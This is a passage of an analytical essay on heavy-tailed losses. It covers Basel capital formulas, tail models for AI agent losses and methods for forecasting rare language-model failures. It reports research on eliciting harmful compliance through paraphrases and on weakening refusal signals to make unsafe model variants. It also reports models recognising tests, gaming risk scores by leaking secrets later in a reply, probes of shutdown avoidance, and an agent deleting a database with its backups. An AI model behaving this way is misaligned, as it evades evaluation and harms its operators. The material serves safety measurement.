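Ames and colleagues wanted to keep the models but make them less fragile. They suggested that regulators set the shape parameter ξ and let each bank estimate only the scale from its own losses. They also proposed estimating the 95% quantile, for which banks have more data, and multiplying it to get the 99.9% quantile. The multiplier would still depend on the tail. If annual losses follow a power law, the 99.9% quantile is 50^ξ times the 95% quantile, or about 23 times when ξ is 0.8 and 109 times when ξ is 1.2. Both proposals would leave the hardest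 judgement to regulators, which would at least make different banks' results comparable, even if the judgement were wrong.

The Basel Committee chose to remove internal models instead. In its March 2016 consultation, it said that the models were too complex, that banks' practices varied too widely for their results to be comparable, and that this variation had eroded confidence in capital ratios. These were regulatory objections, and the Committee did not conclude that operational losses have an infinite mean. Moscadelli (2016), in *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test*, told Italian bankers that the planned replacement would keep one element of the old approach, the collection of loss data.

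The final Basel III reforms of December 2017 replaced all the earlier methods with one formula:

capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8).

BIC, the business indicator component, is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of the bank's income and business volume, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years.

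The logarithm makes the formula much less sensitive to a single large loss than a fitted tail is. If BIC and LC are both $3 billion, the required capital is $3 billion. A new $1 billion loss raises the ten-year average by $100 million and LC by $1.5 billion, but the capital requirement rises by only 13%, to $3.4 billion. The power-law model in the earlier example would have raised it by more than 80%.

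The main objection is that the formula responds too little to differences in risk. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) had argued that internal models would produce capital more relevant to a bank's actual risk. Basel II also assigned each business line a fixed percentage of income, but according to slides from the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, these percentages did not match the differences in risk between the lines. The 2017 formula does not set separate percentages for business lines. A bank that improves its controls has to wait for lower losses to enter a ten-year average before its capital requirement reflects them, and a bank that takes on a new risk may see no increase until it suffers a loss.

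These are real drawbacks, but the comparison can make internal models look better than they are. When a capital figure nearly doubles after one loss, much of that sensitivity is to chance and to the choice of distribution. The 2013 paper also predicted that internal models would give lower capital than the standardised method, so banks had a financial reason to prefer them whether or not they measured risk better.

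The European Union has applied the formula since January 2025. Risk Management Magazine (2025) describes it as a single standardised method based on the business indicator component. The United Kingdom plans to start applying it in January 2027. In the United States, banks strongly opposed a 2023 proposal to adopt a version of it.

The Committee also lets countries ignore past losses by fixing the logarithmic term at 1, and the European Union has done so. Its larger banks must still record their operational losses, but a new loss no longer changes the minimum capital the formula requires.

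## Applying cyber and bank tails to AI agents

Until someone fits a tail to real agent losses, analysts have to take the tail index from other kinds of loss. Estimates from cyber and bank studies range from about 0.3 to well above 1, so an analyst could justify either an infinite or a finite mean by choosing which study to use. It is sounder to work out what could make agent losses fat-tailed, and then use an estimate from losses with the same cause.

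### Where a fat tail could come from

One likely cause is the size of the companies that use agents. Company sizes follow a power law with a tail index near 1. Suppose a serious failure destroys a random fraction F of a company's value S, and F is unrelated to S. For large x,

P(FS > x) ≈ E[F^α] · P(S > x),

where α is the tail index of company size and E[F^α] is the average of F^α. The losses therefore have the same tail index as the companies. If α is 1 and F is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance that a failure costs more than $1 billion is half the chance that the company is worth more than $1 billion.

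F probably depends on size, because a large company is less likely to let one agent reach everything it owns. If losses grew only as the square root of company size, their tail index would be 2 and their mean would be finite. The fat tail also describes losses across the whole population of companies. An insurer with customers of every size is exposed to it, but a small retailer can't lose much more than its own value.

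A fault shared by many copies of an agent multiplies the loss by the number of customers it reaches. Trout and colleagues cite a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, and a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after a week because it made the model too flattering. Shared faults produce a fat tail only if some components have vastly more users than others. This seems true of software, since Henderson and colleagues found a tail index of 0.74 for the number of insured organisations hit by one cyber event. Of the borrowed estimates, this one probably transfers best, because agents rely on many of the same suppliers. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on.

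Some industry practices make shared failures less likely. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a second model provider as a backup, and that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to spread. Security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale.

Failures can also cascade from one agent to another. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves between agents, though none has yet caused a major loss. If each compromised agent compromises m others on average, and m is below 1, an outbreak reaches 1/(1 − m) agents on average. In the standard model of such outbreaks, sizes follow a power law with a tail index of only 0.5 up to a cutoff. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average outbreak from 10 agents to 100, and the cutoff from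 roughly 200 agents to 20,000.

### Perrier's threshold model

A small change can sometimes push a system past a threshold and cause a sudden large loss. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models this with a control parameter c that fluctuates at random and could represent computing resources, the degree of autonomy or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value c*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above c*, it moves to a new state x, and the loss increases with x.

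Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance that c crosses c*. If so, an operator could limit the risk of catastrophe by monitoring c and keeping it well below c*, without needing data on catastrophes.

The theorem assumes that x becomes infinite as c approaches c* from above. Suppose x is proportional to (c − c*)^(−m) and the loss is proportional to x^p. The loss then exceeds y only if c falls in an interval just above c* whose width is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). If c is about equally likely to fall anywhere near c*, the losses follow a power law with tail index 1/(mp).

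Perrier's formula counts the values of c beyond this strip, where losses are smaller, so the inequality is reversed. The practical advice still holds, because a large loss requires a crossing. But the chance of a crossing is only an upper limit on the chance of a very large loss, and may be far higher than the actual chance.

The paper's main example does not satisfy the theorem's assumption. It uses a fold, the simplest tipping point in catastrophe theory, with the potential function V(x) = x³ − cx. The stable state is x = √(c/3), which is zero at the threshold and grows smoothly above it. A huge loss requires a c far above the threshold, so the loss has a fat tail only if c has one. If c follows a bell curve and the loss is proportional to x², the loss has a thin tail.

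Crossing a threshold produces a fat tail only if the damage grows without limit near the threshold or the control parameter is already fat-tailed. Perrier presents no data on either condition. Overloaded services come close to the theorem's assumption. In a simple queue, the average wait is proportional to 1/(1 − load), where a load of 1 means full capacity. If agents' requests push the load to random levels just below 1, average waits follow a power law with a tail index of 1, at least until customers give up.

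### What could limit the losses

Permissions are the most direct limit on losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* multiplies each action's risk score by how irreversible the action is, so a read-only action scores zero. In the paper's tests, irreversibility was the most important of the five factors in the score. Reversibility limits losses such as deleted databases if the agent can't reach the backups, but at PocketOS it could. A score of zero also understates the risk to confidential data, because an agent that can only read may still leak what it reads.

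The same paper tested controls that used an agent's recorded actions to decide when to review or isolate its work. On 1,000 real coding-agent traces, these controls reduced expected shortfall at the 95% level by 72%. The agents' actions were real, but the dollar losses came from the paper's own rules. Lower expected shortfall also does not necessarily mean a thinner tail. If a control made every loss 72% smaller, expected shortfall would fall by 72% but the tail index would not change.

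A spending cap can remove the tail only if it always holds. Suppose an agent's uncapped losses follow the Pareto distribution in the first section's table, with a tail index of 0.74, so that one loss in 330 exceeds $10 million. A $1 million cap that fails one time in 100, regardless of the size of the loss, would reduce this to one in 33,000, but the tail index above $1 million would still be 0.74 and the mean would still be infinite.

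Shutdown works differently because its value depends on speed. Suppose a loss doubles every d hours until someone stops it, which takes T hours on average, and the chance of stopping it in the next minute never changes. The final loss follows a power law with tail index

α = d/(T ln 2).

If the loss doubles every hour and stopping it takes an hour on average, α is 1.44. If stopping it takes two hours, α is 0.72 and the mean is infinite. Faster detection can therefore change the shape of the tail as well as the size of a typical loss. A loss that grew by a fixed amount each hour would follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution instead.

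Defenders may also react more strongly as losses mount, as companies did when they shut down their computers during NotPetya. If the chance of stopping a loss keeps rising as the loss grows, the tail eventually falls faster than any power law. But people can't react in time to every failure. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the Binance thieves emptied five wallets within four minutes, so only automatic limits would have worked.

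### Are the tails getting thicker?

Incidents per use seem to be falling, but Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing, which they call a sign of "thickening tails". Besides the Air Canada and Wolf River Electric cases, they cite two kinds of lawsuit from 2026. Some allege that AI systems practised law without a licence. A growing number are wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

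They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability and safety. Their most vivid example is Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which, with their safeguards off, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

A record loss can rise because there are more losses, because all losses get larger, or because the tail index falls. Only a lower tail index means a thicker tail in the statistical sense. If every loss became ten times larger, the record would also become ten times larger, but the tail index would stay the same. Trout and colleagues attribute the trend to AI applications becoming more consequential, which mainly describes larger losses overall.

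More incidents would also raise the record loss, by a factor of about 2.5 a year in the first section's example. The jump from a refund dispute to tens of millions of dollars in three years is much bigger than that rate would produce. But the Air Canada case was a well-known story from 2022, and nobody has shown that it was the year's largest AI loss. The Wolf River figure is an allegation, and the wrongful-death figures are predictions. More lawsuits would also bring more large claims to light even if the harms had not changed, and Trout and colleagues report about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024.

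The Mythos example is better evidence that the possible loss from one incident has changed, because it involves a new capability. But it concerns only possible losses, so it can't show that the tail of actual losses has changed.

A better test is the share of losses above $1 million that also exceed $10 million. For a power law, this share is 10^(−α), regardless of the number of losses. It is 10% when α is 1 and about 20% when α is 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, an analyst would need about 200 losses above $1 million from each period, far more than the public record of agent losses contains.

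For now, the insurers' examples are good evidence that the worst losses will keep growing, but weak evidence that the tail index is falling. As exposure grows, insurers need premiums and reserves that keep up with usage, but if the tail index falls, the average loss could become useless for setting either.

### Borrowing a distribution

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using "lookalike" distributions until enough AI data exist. The simplest lookalike is the loss distribution of the process that the AI replaces. If an agent takes over payment approvals from clerks, an analyst would first assume that its losses follow the same distribution as losses from the clerks' errors, then refit and test the distribution as the agent's own losses accumulate.

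This approach misses failures that clerks could never cause. Perrier's other version adds a small probability ε of an extreme loss, drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (1 − ε) · P(ordinary loss > x) + ε · (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose ordinary losses average $20,000, ε is 1% and σ is $1 million. The overall mean is about $40,000 if ξ is 0.5, $70,000 if ξ is 0.8 and $120,000 if ξ is 0.9, and it is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. The ordinary losses, which make up 99% of the data, don't help to estimate ξ.

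An analyst needs far fewer losses to correct ε than to correct ξ. If none of about 300 losses is an extreme draw, the analyst could say with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%. If ε is 1%, collecting 40 extreme draws to estimate ξ would take about 4,000 losses. Perrier suggests that experts choose both values and revise them later, but in practice the expert's choice of ξ could go unrevised for years.

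A tail estimate borrowed from other data should therefore come from losses with a similar cause. Cyber accumulation events are a reasonable proxy for a fault in a widely used model. Bank operational losses seem closer to the losses from an agent with authority over a company's money, though pooling different banks can make the tail look heavier than it is. The French police data mostly describe frauds against individuals, so they are a poor guide to either kind of loss.

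### How much ten losses add

Bayesian updating makes the weight of the borrowed evidence explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown tail index α, and revises it as losses arrive. A prior on α is also a prior on ξ, which equals 1/α. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 1.5 for ξ in operational risk, which corresponds to an α between 0.67 and 3.3.

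Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, use a gamma distribution as the prior for α. (They write the tail index as ξ.) If the gamma distribution has shape k and rate r, the prior mean of α is k/r. After n losses above a threshold L that follow an exact Pareto distribution, the mean becomes

(k + n) / (r + Σ ln(Xᵢ/L)).

In effect, the prior counts as k earlier losses. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* works through a case in which a regulator's prior has a standard deviation equal to half its mean, so k is 4. It also adds an expert's opinion and finds that the estimate becomes steadier. A steadier estimate is useful only if the prior and the expert are roughly right, since a bad prior can also make the estimate steady.

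Suppose a company has ten agent losses above $1 million: $1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.5 and 6 million. If each loss is divided by $1 million, the logarithms add up to about 6.68, so the losses alone give a tail index of 10/6.68, or about 1.5. The table combines these losses with two priors centred on 1. The stronger prior covers roughly the range that Moscadelli found across banks' business lines.

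| | Prior worth 10 losses | Prior worth 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tail index before (95% range) | 1.00 (0.48 to 1.71) | 1.00 (0.71 to 1.33) |
| Mean tail index after ten losses (95% range) | 1.20 (0.73 to 1.78) | 1.07 (0.80 to 1.39) |
| Chance of an infinite mean before | 54% | 52% |
| Chance of an infinite mean after | 24% | 33% |

With the stronger prior, ten fairly mild losses move the estimate only from 1.00 to 1.07. With the weaker prior, the estimate moves further, but the chance of an infinite mean is still about one in four. Changing only the largest loss, from $6 million to $600 million, would raise the chance of an infinite mean to 64% with the weaker prior and 59% with the stronger one.

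The expected loss is even harder to estimate. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that a gamma prior always leaves some probability that α is 1 or less, which makes the predicted mean infinite however many losses are observed. They suggest ruling out values of α below some limit greater than 1, but the estimate then depends largely on the limit chosen. With the stronger prior and the original ten losses, a limit of 1.1 gives an average of about $6 million for losses above $1 million, while a limit of 1.01 gives about $14 million. An analyst who sets such a limit is assuming a finite mean and should say so.

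### Tails that change over time

All these methods treat the tail as fixed, but agents and their uses keep changing. Hofert, Chavez-Demoulin and Embrechts (2014), in *An extreme value approach for modeling Operational Risk losses depending on covariates*, show how to let a peaks-over-threshold model change. Covariates are recorded characteristics that may affect the losses, such as the bank's business line. The yearly rate λ of large losses depends on the business line b and the time t:

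log λ = f(b) + h(t).

Here f gives each business line its own level, and h is a smooth curve fitted to the data. The shape ξ and the scale can vary in the same way. A penalty on sharp bends keeps the curves from following every chance fluctuation.

The model was applied to 950 publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2013, with the tail fitted to the half above £11 million. In the best-fitting version, frequency and scale changed over time, but ξ differed only between business lines. In 80% of cases, the estimates of ξ suggested that the mean might be infinite. Loss frequency grew over the period, probably because reporting improved.

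The constant ξ gives mild support for borrowing a tail index. However, a change of 0.3 in ξ between the first and second halves of the period could easily go undetected with about 475 losses in the tail and ξ near 1. The data also lacked company size, so the model could not distinguish a riskier business line from one with bigger companies. Embrechts, Mizgier and Chen included firm-specific information in *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates* and found that a time-varying model fitted better than the classical one.

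Useful covariates for agents would include the model version, the number of tasks, the spending cap and the value of the assets the agent can access. An analyst could let these affect frequency and scale while holding ξ constant within each type of loss. Estimating a separate ξ for each model release would require far more large losses than any release is likely to produce before the next one comes out.

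The main objection is that agents' capabilities change faster than tail data accumulate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A company that has eight losses a year above $1 million would need 15 months to collect ten of them. At that rate of doubling, the horizon would grow about 18-fold over those 15 months.

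The company could give old losses less weight, but its estimate would be much less precise. If it halved the weight of each loss every 3.6 months, its record would never count for more than about 3.5 current losses, no matter how many years it collected data, so the borrowed prior would always dominate the estimate.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons were less certain. It is less clear how well the horizon reflects ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41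 times Google's.

A longer task horizon also doesn't necessarily produce a heavier tail. If the fat tail comes mainly from the sizes of companies and the popularity of shared software, ξ could stay roughly constant through many model releases, while frequency and scale would need to be revised often. Holding ξ constant is riskiest when a new model can cause a kind of loss that earlier models could not, or when companies give agents access to assets that were previously off limits to them.

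## Forecasting rare agent failures from evaluations

A company that waits for losses learns about a rare failure only after it has happened, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Developers can also use tests to forecast how often failures will happen. They measure how close a model comes to failing on each test input, then extrapolate to the far larger number of inputs it will receive in use. An analyst can combine this forecast with a severity tail taken from other data.

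### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of inputs, while ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that at this scale a one-in-a-million behaviour would still occur thousands of times a day. A test of 1,000 inputs would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

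Larger tests improve estimates of rare failures only slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that measuring a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples, enough to see it roughly ten times. Even for models that made no errors on a million school maths problems, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 5.3 per million. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because each test may be a task with hundreds of steps, and few developers could afford to run a million of them.

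### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to learn more from each test input. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. An input's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that the model's output shows a given behaviour. Inputs with a p of one in a million and one in a trillion would both pass an ordinary test, but the first is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour.

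If the behaviour is a specific sentence, a developer can calculate its probability p in one pass through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. This takes little compute, but it misses cases where the model gives the same information in other words. For broader behaviours, the developer has to run the same input many times and count the failures. With 100 runs per input, the estimate will almost always be zero when p is far below 1%.

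The method then converts each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of inputs that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. In other words, the scores have an exponential tail, which is the ξ = 0 case of the limit theorems for extremes. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the highest score then approaches.

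The reason to expect a straight line is an analogy with training. As a language model trains for longer, its average prediction error (the negative log of the probability it gives to the right word) tends to fall along a power law. Training is a kind of search, and so is drawing more inputs and keeping the riskiest, so −log p for the riskiest input might also fall along a power law. This makes the line plausible, but it needs to be tested on each model.

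### From 1,000 test inputs to 100,000

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 test inputs and keeps the ten highest scores. About one input in 1,000 should score above the highest of these, and about one in 100 above the tenth highest. Each of the ten scores therefore comes with an estimate of S. The developer plots log S against the score, fits a straight line by least squares and extends it to S = 1/100,000. In general, the score that one input in n exceeds is

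ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

In the invented example below, the ten points lie exactly on a line. The developer observes the top two rows and forecasts the other two.

| One input in ... exceeds | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.03 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
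| 100,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two-thirds. With each increase, the highest failure probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, then to 10⁻⁴ and about 10^−2.7. No test input had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, but the riskiest of 100,000 inputs should have about a 0.2% chance.

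Jones and colleagues call that figure the worst-query risk. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n inputs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the 100,000 inputs in the example follow the line, the aggregate risk is about 0.6%, and the riskiest input accounts for roughly a third of it.

With only ten points, the slope of the line has a standard error of about a third of its value, even if the tail is exactly exponential. If the scores rose a third more slowly with each tenfold step, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 0.03% instead of 0.2%. If they rose a third faster, it would be 0.9%.

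### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with a specific harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

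The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a forecast from a lognormal distribution fitted to −log p across the whole test set. The lognormal fit depends mostly on ordinary requests, which carry little information about the riskiest ones.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

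In another experiment, closer to what agents do, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

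They also suggest that forecasting for billions of inputs would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 inputs to a billion takes six tenfold increases, and their experiments covered at most three.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results on real prompts. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-case probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

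Those figures probably overstate the problem for a careful developer. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test set and represented the tail poorly. Choosing each model's worst deployment size also makes the errors look bigger. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too high for four of five other measures, so a developer can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

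### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise from the random selection of test inputs. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten points, it tends to raise the forecast, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. In the invented example, the average bias would raise the forecast for 10,000 inputs from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Assigning slightly different values of S to the ten scores can remove this bias, but the random scatter remains.

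Curvature in the tail causes another part of the error. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the highest scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low. If the tail is lighter, or the scores have a ceiling, the forecast is too high.

The most dangerous forecasting error comes from kinds of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a new type of attack that nearly always works. A test set of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten. If the test set contains none, a line fitted to the test scores describes only ordinary inputs. If the scores on those inputs carry no information about the attack, fitting the line differently won't improve the forecast.

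### Training a model to be predictable

To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far it misses the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. New random splits keep the model from fitting only one division of the data.

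A model could become more predictable by becoming worse, for instance by failing on the test inputs as often as on the rare ones. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance that the model would leak a secret rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

The researchers tested the method on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a simulated agent that had to avoid traps on a grid. In the password game, it cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so a typical forecast went from being wrong by a factor of more than 50 to being wrong by a factor of about two. Training the model simply to leak less cut the squared error less than sixfold. On the grid, the method cut the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent simply to do better cut it 15-fold.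 The method had an advantage there only after the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts.

The password result is less useful than it sounds because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a company hardly needs an accurate forecast of a failure that unlikely. A gentler version of the training, which changes the model as little as possible, cut the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on toxic WildChat prompts. The gain is modest, but the resulting model still resembles the original. Earlier training runs on WildChat had broken the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

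Schwarzer and Niekum built both main test settings so that the original forecast would usually fail. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from the password game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

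### Measuring each probability with fewer samples

The forecast is only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities it uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a few samples can easily mislead. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

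Nobody could afford 10,000 samples for every input, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusals. They sample replies x from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful reply. With k samples, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ)/P_unsafe(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply in 100 of 500 samples, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001/500, or 2 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful replies at all.

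If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few samples with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two versions, or by using the unsafe version only for the start of each reply. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

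Because the estimates took less compute, the researchers could also study how wording affects compliance. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would comply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst paraphrase. A test set with one wording per request could easily miss this effect.

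Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrased requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the fraction of test requests with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was fairly easy because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split would put paraphrases of the same request in both. For any τ above the highest p in the test set, the formula gives a chance of zero, however large n is. To forecast higher values, a developer still needs something like the Gumbel-tail line, which could use these better estimates of p.

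Importance sampling is harder for agents because the weights for successive steps multiply. Over a long task, a few runs can dominate the estimate, much as a few huge losses dominate an average. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but tested only single replies. Importance sampling can also miss rare failures entirely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined failures in small models with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over possible inputs often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero, which would falsely reassure a developer.

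Other methods avoid making an unsafe model. Liu and colleagues pause the model partway through its replies, copy the replies that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. They then weight the remaining replies so that the estimate stays correct on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second and 10% of those reach a third, the overall probability is 1 in 1,000. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so Eshra and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long replies. But the probabilities apply to artificial prompts that the method generates, and the paper warns against reading these probabilities as rates in real use.

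### When real use differs from the tests

A forecast from test inputs assumes that real inputs follow the same distribution. Overall similarity isn't enough, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. Real inputs also shift as users change their habits and attackers adapt to each model.

OpenAI reduces the mismatch by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the failure rate after release. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started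 using the method in its safety reviews.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, not to changes in what users asked. Their method counts failures directly, so it can't replace extrapolation for the rarest ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

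A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, every elicitation probability from that test will be too low. The forecast could then be wrong even if the ten highest scores lie on a perfectly straight line. Simulated deployments drew much less suspicion, and their rates on three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

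For agents, a realistic test also needs realistic tools, but developers can't safely test an unreleased agent on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks from OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, another model could not reliably tell simulated work from real work, and picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those resources. This is promising for coding, where developers can save the exact state of the files. The tools of an agent that negotiates with suppliers or moves money would be harder to simulate.

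### Adding a severity tail

All these methods forecast how likely a failure is, but not how much damage it would do. An elicitation probability for "deletes the live database" is the same whether the database holds a week of test data or a hospital's records.

A loss estimate starts with the expected number of failures in a year, which is the number of tasks multiplied by the average elicitation probability across those tasks. The worst-query risk describes only one input, so it can't replace that average. If an agent does 10 million tasks a year and the forecast average is 2 in a million, the company should expect 20 failures a year. If cost is unrelated to the probability of failure, losses above x occur at a rate of 20 × P(X > x) a year. Under the Pareto distribution in the first section's table, one loss in 330 exceeds $10 million, so the company should expect such a loss about every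 16 years.

The next table shows how the 100-year loss depends on both parts of the estimate. Each row uses a Pareto distribution with a median loss of $10,000.

| Tail index α | 2 failures a year | 20 failures a year | 200 failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $215,000 | $1 million | $4.6 million |
| 0.74 | $5 million | $113 million | $2.5 billion |

A fatter tail makes the 100-year loss more sensitive to errors in the frequency forecast. A tenfold error in frequency multiplies that loss by 10^(1/α), which is 4.6 when the tail index α is 1.5 and about 22 when α is 0.74. The tail index matters even more in this example, since lowering α from 1.5 to 0.74 at 20 failures a year raises the 100-year loss about 110-fold. A company could therefore forecast frequency perfectly and still have little idea of its worst losses.

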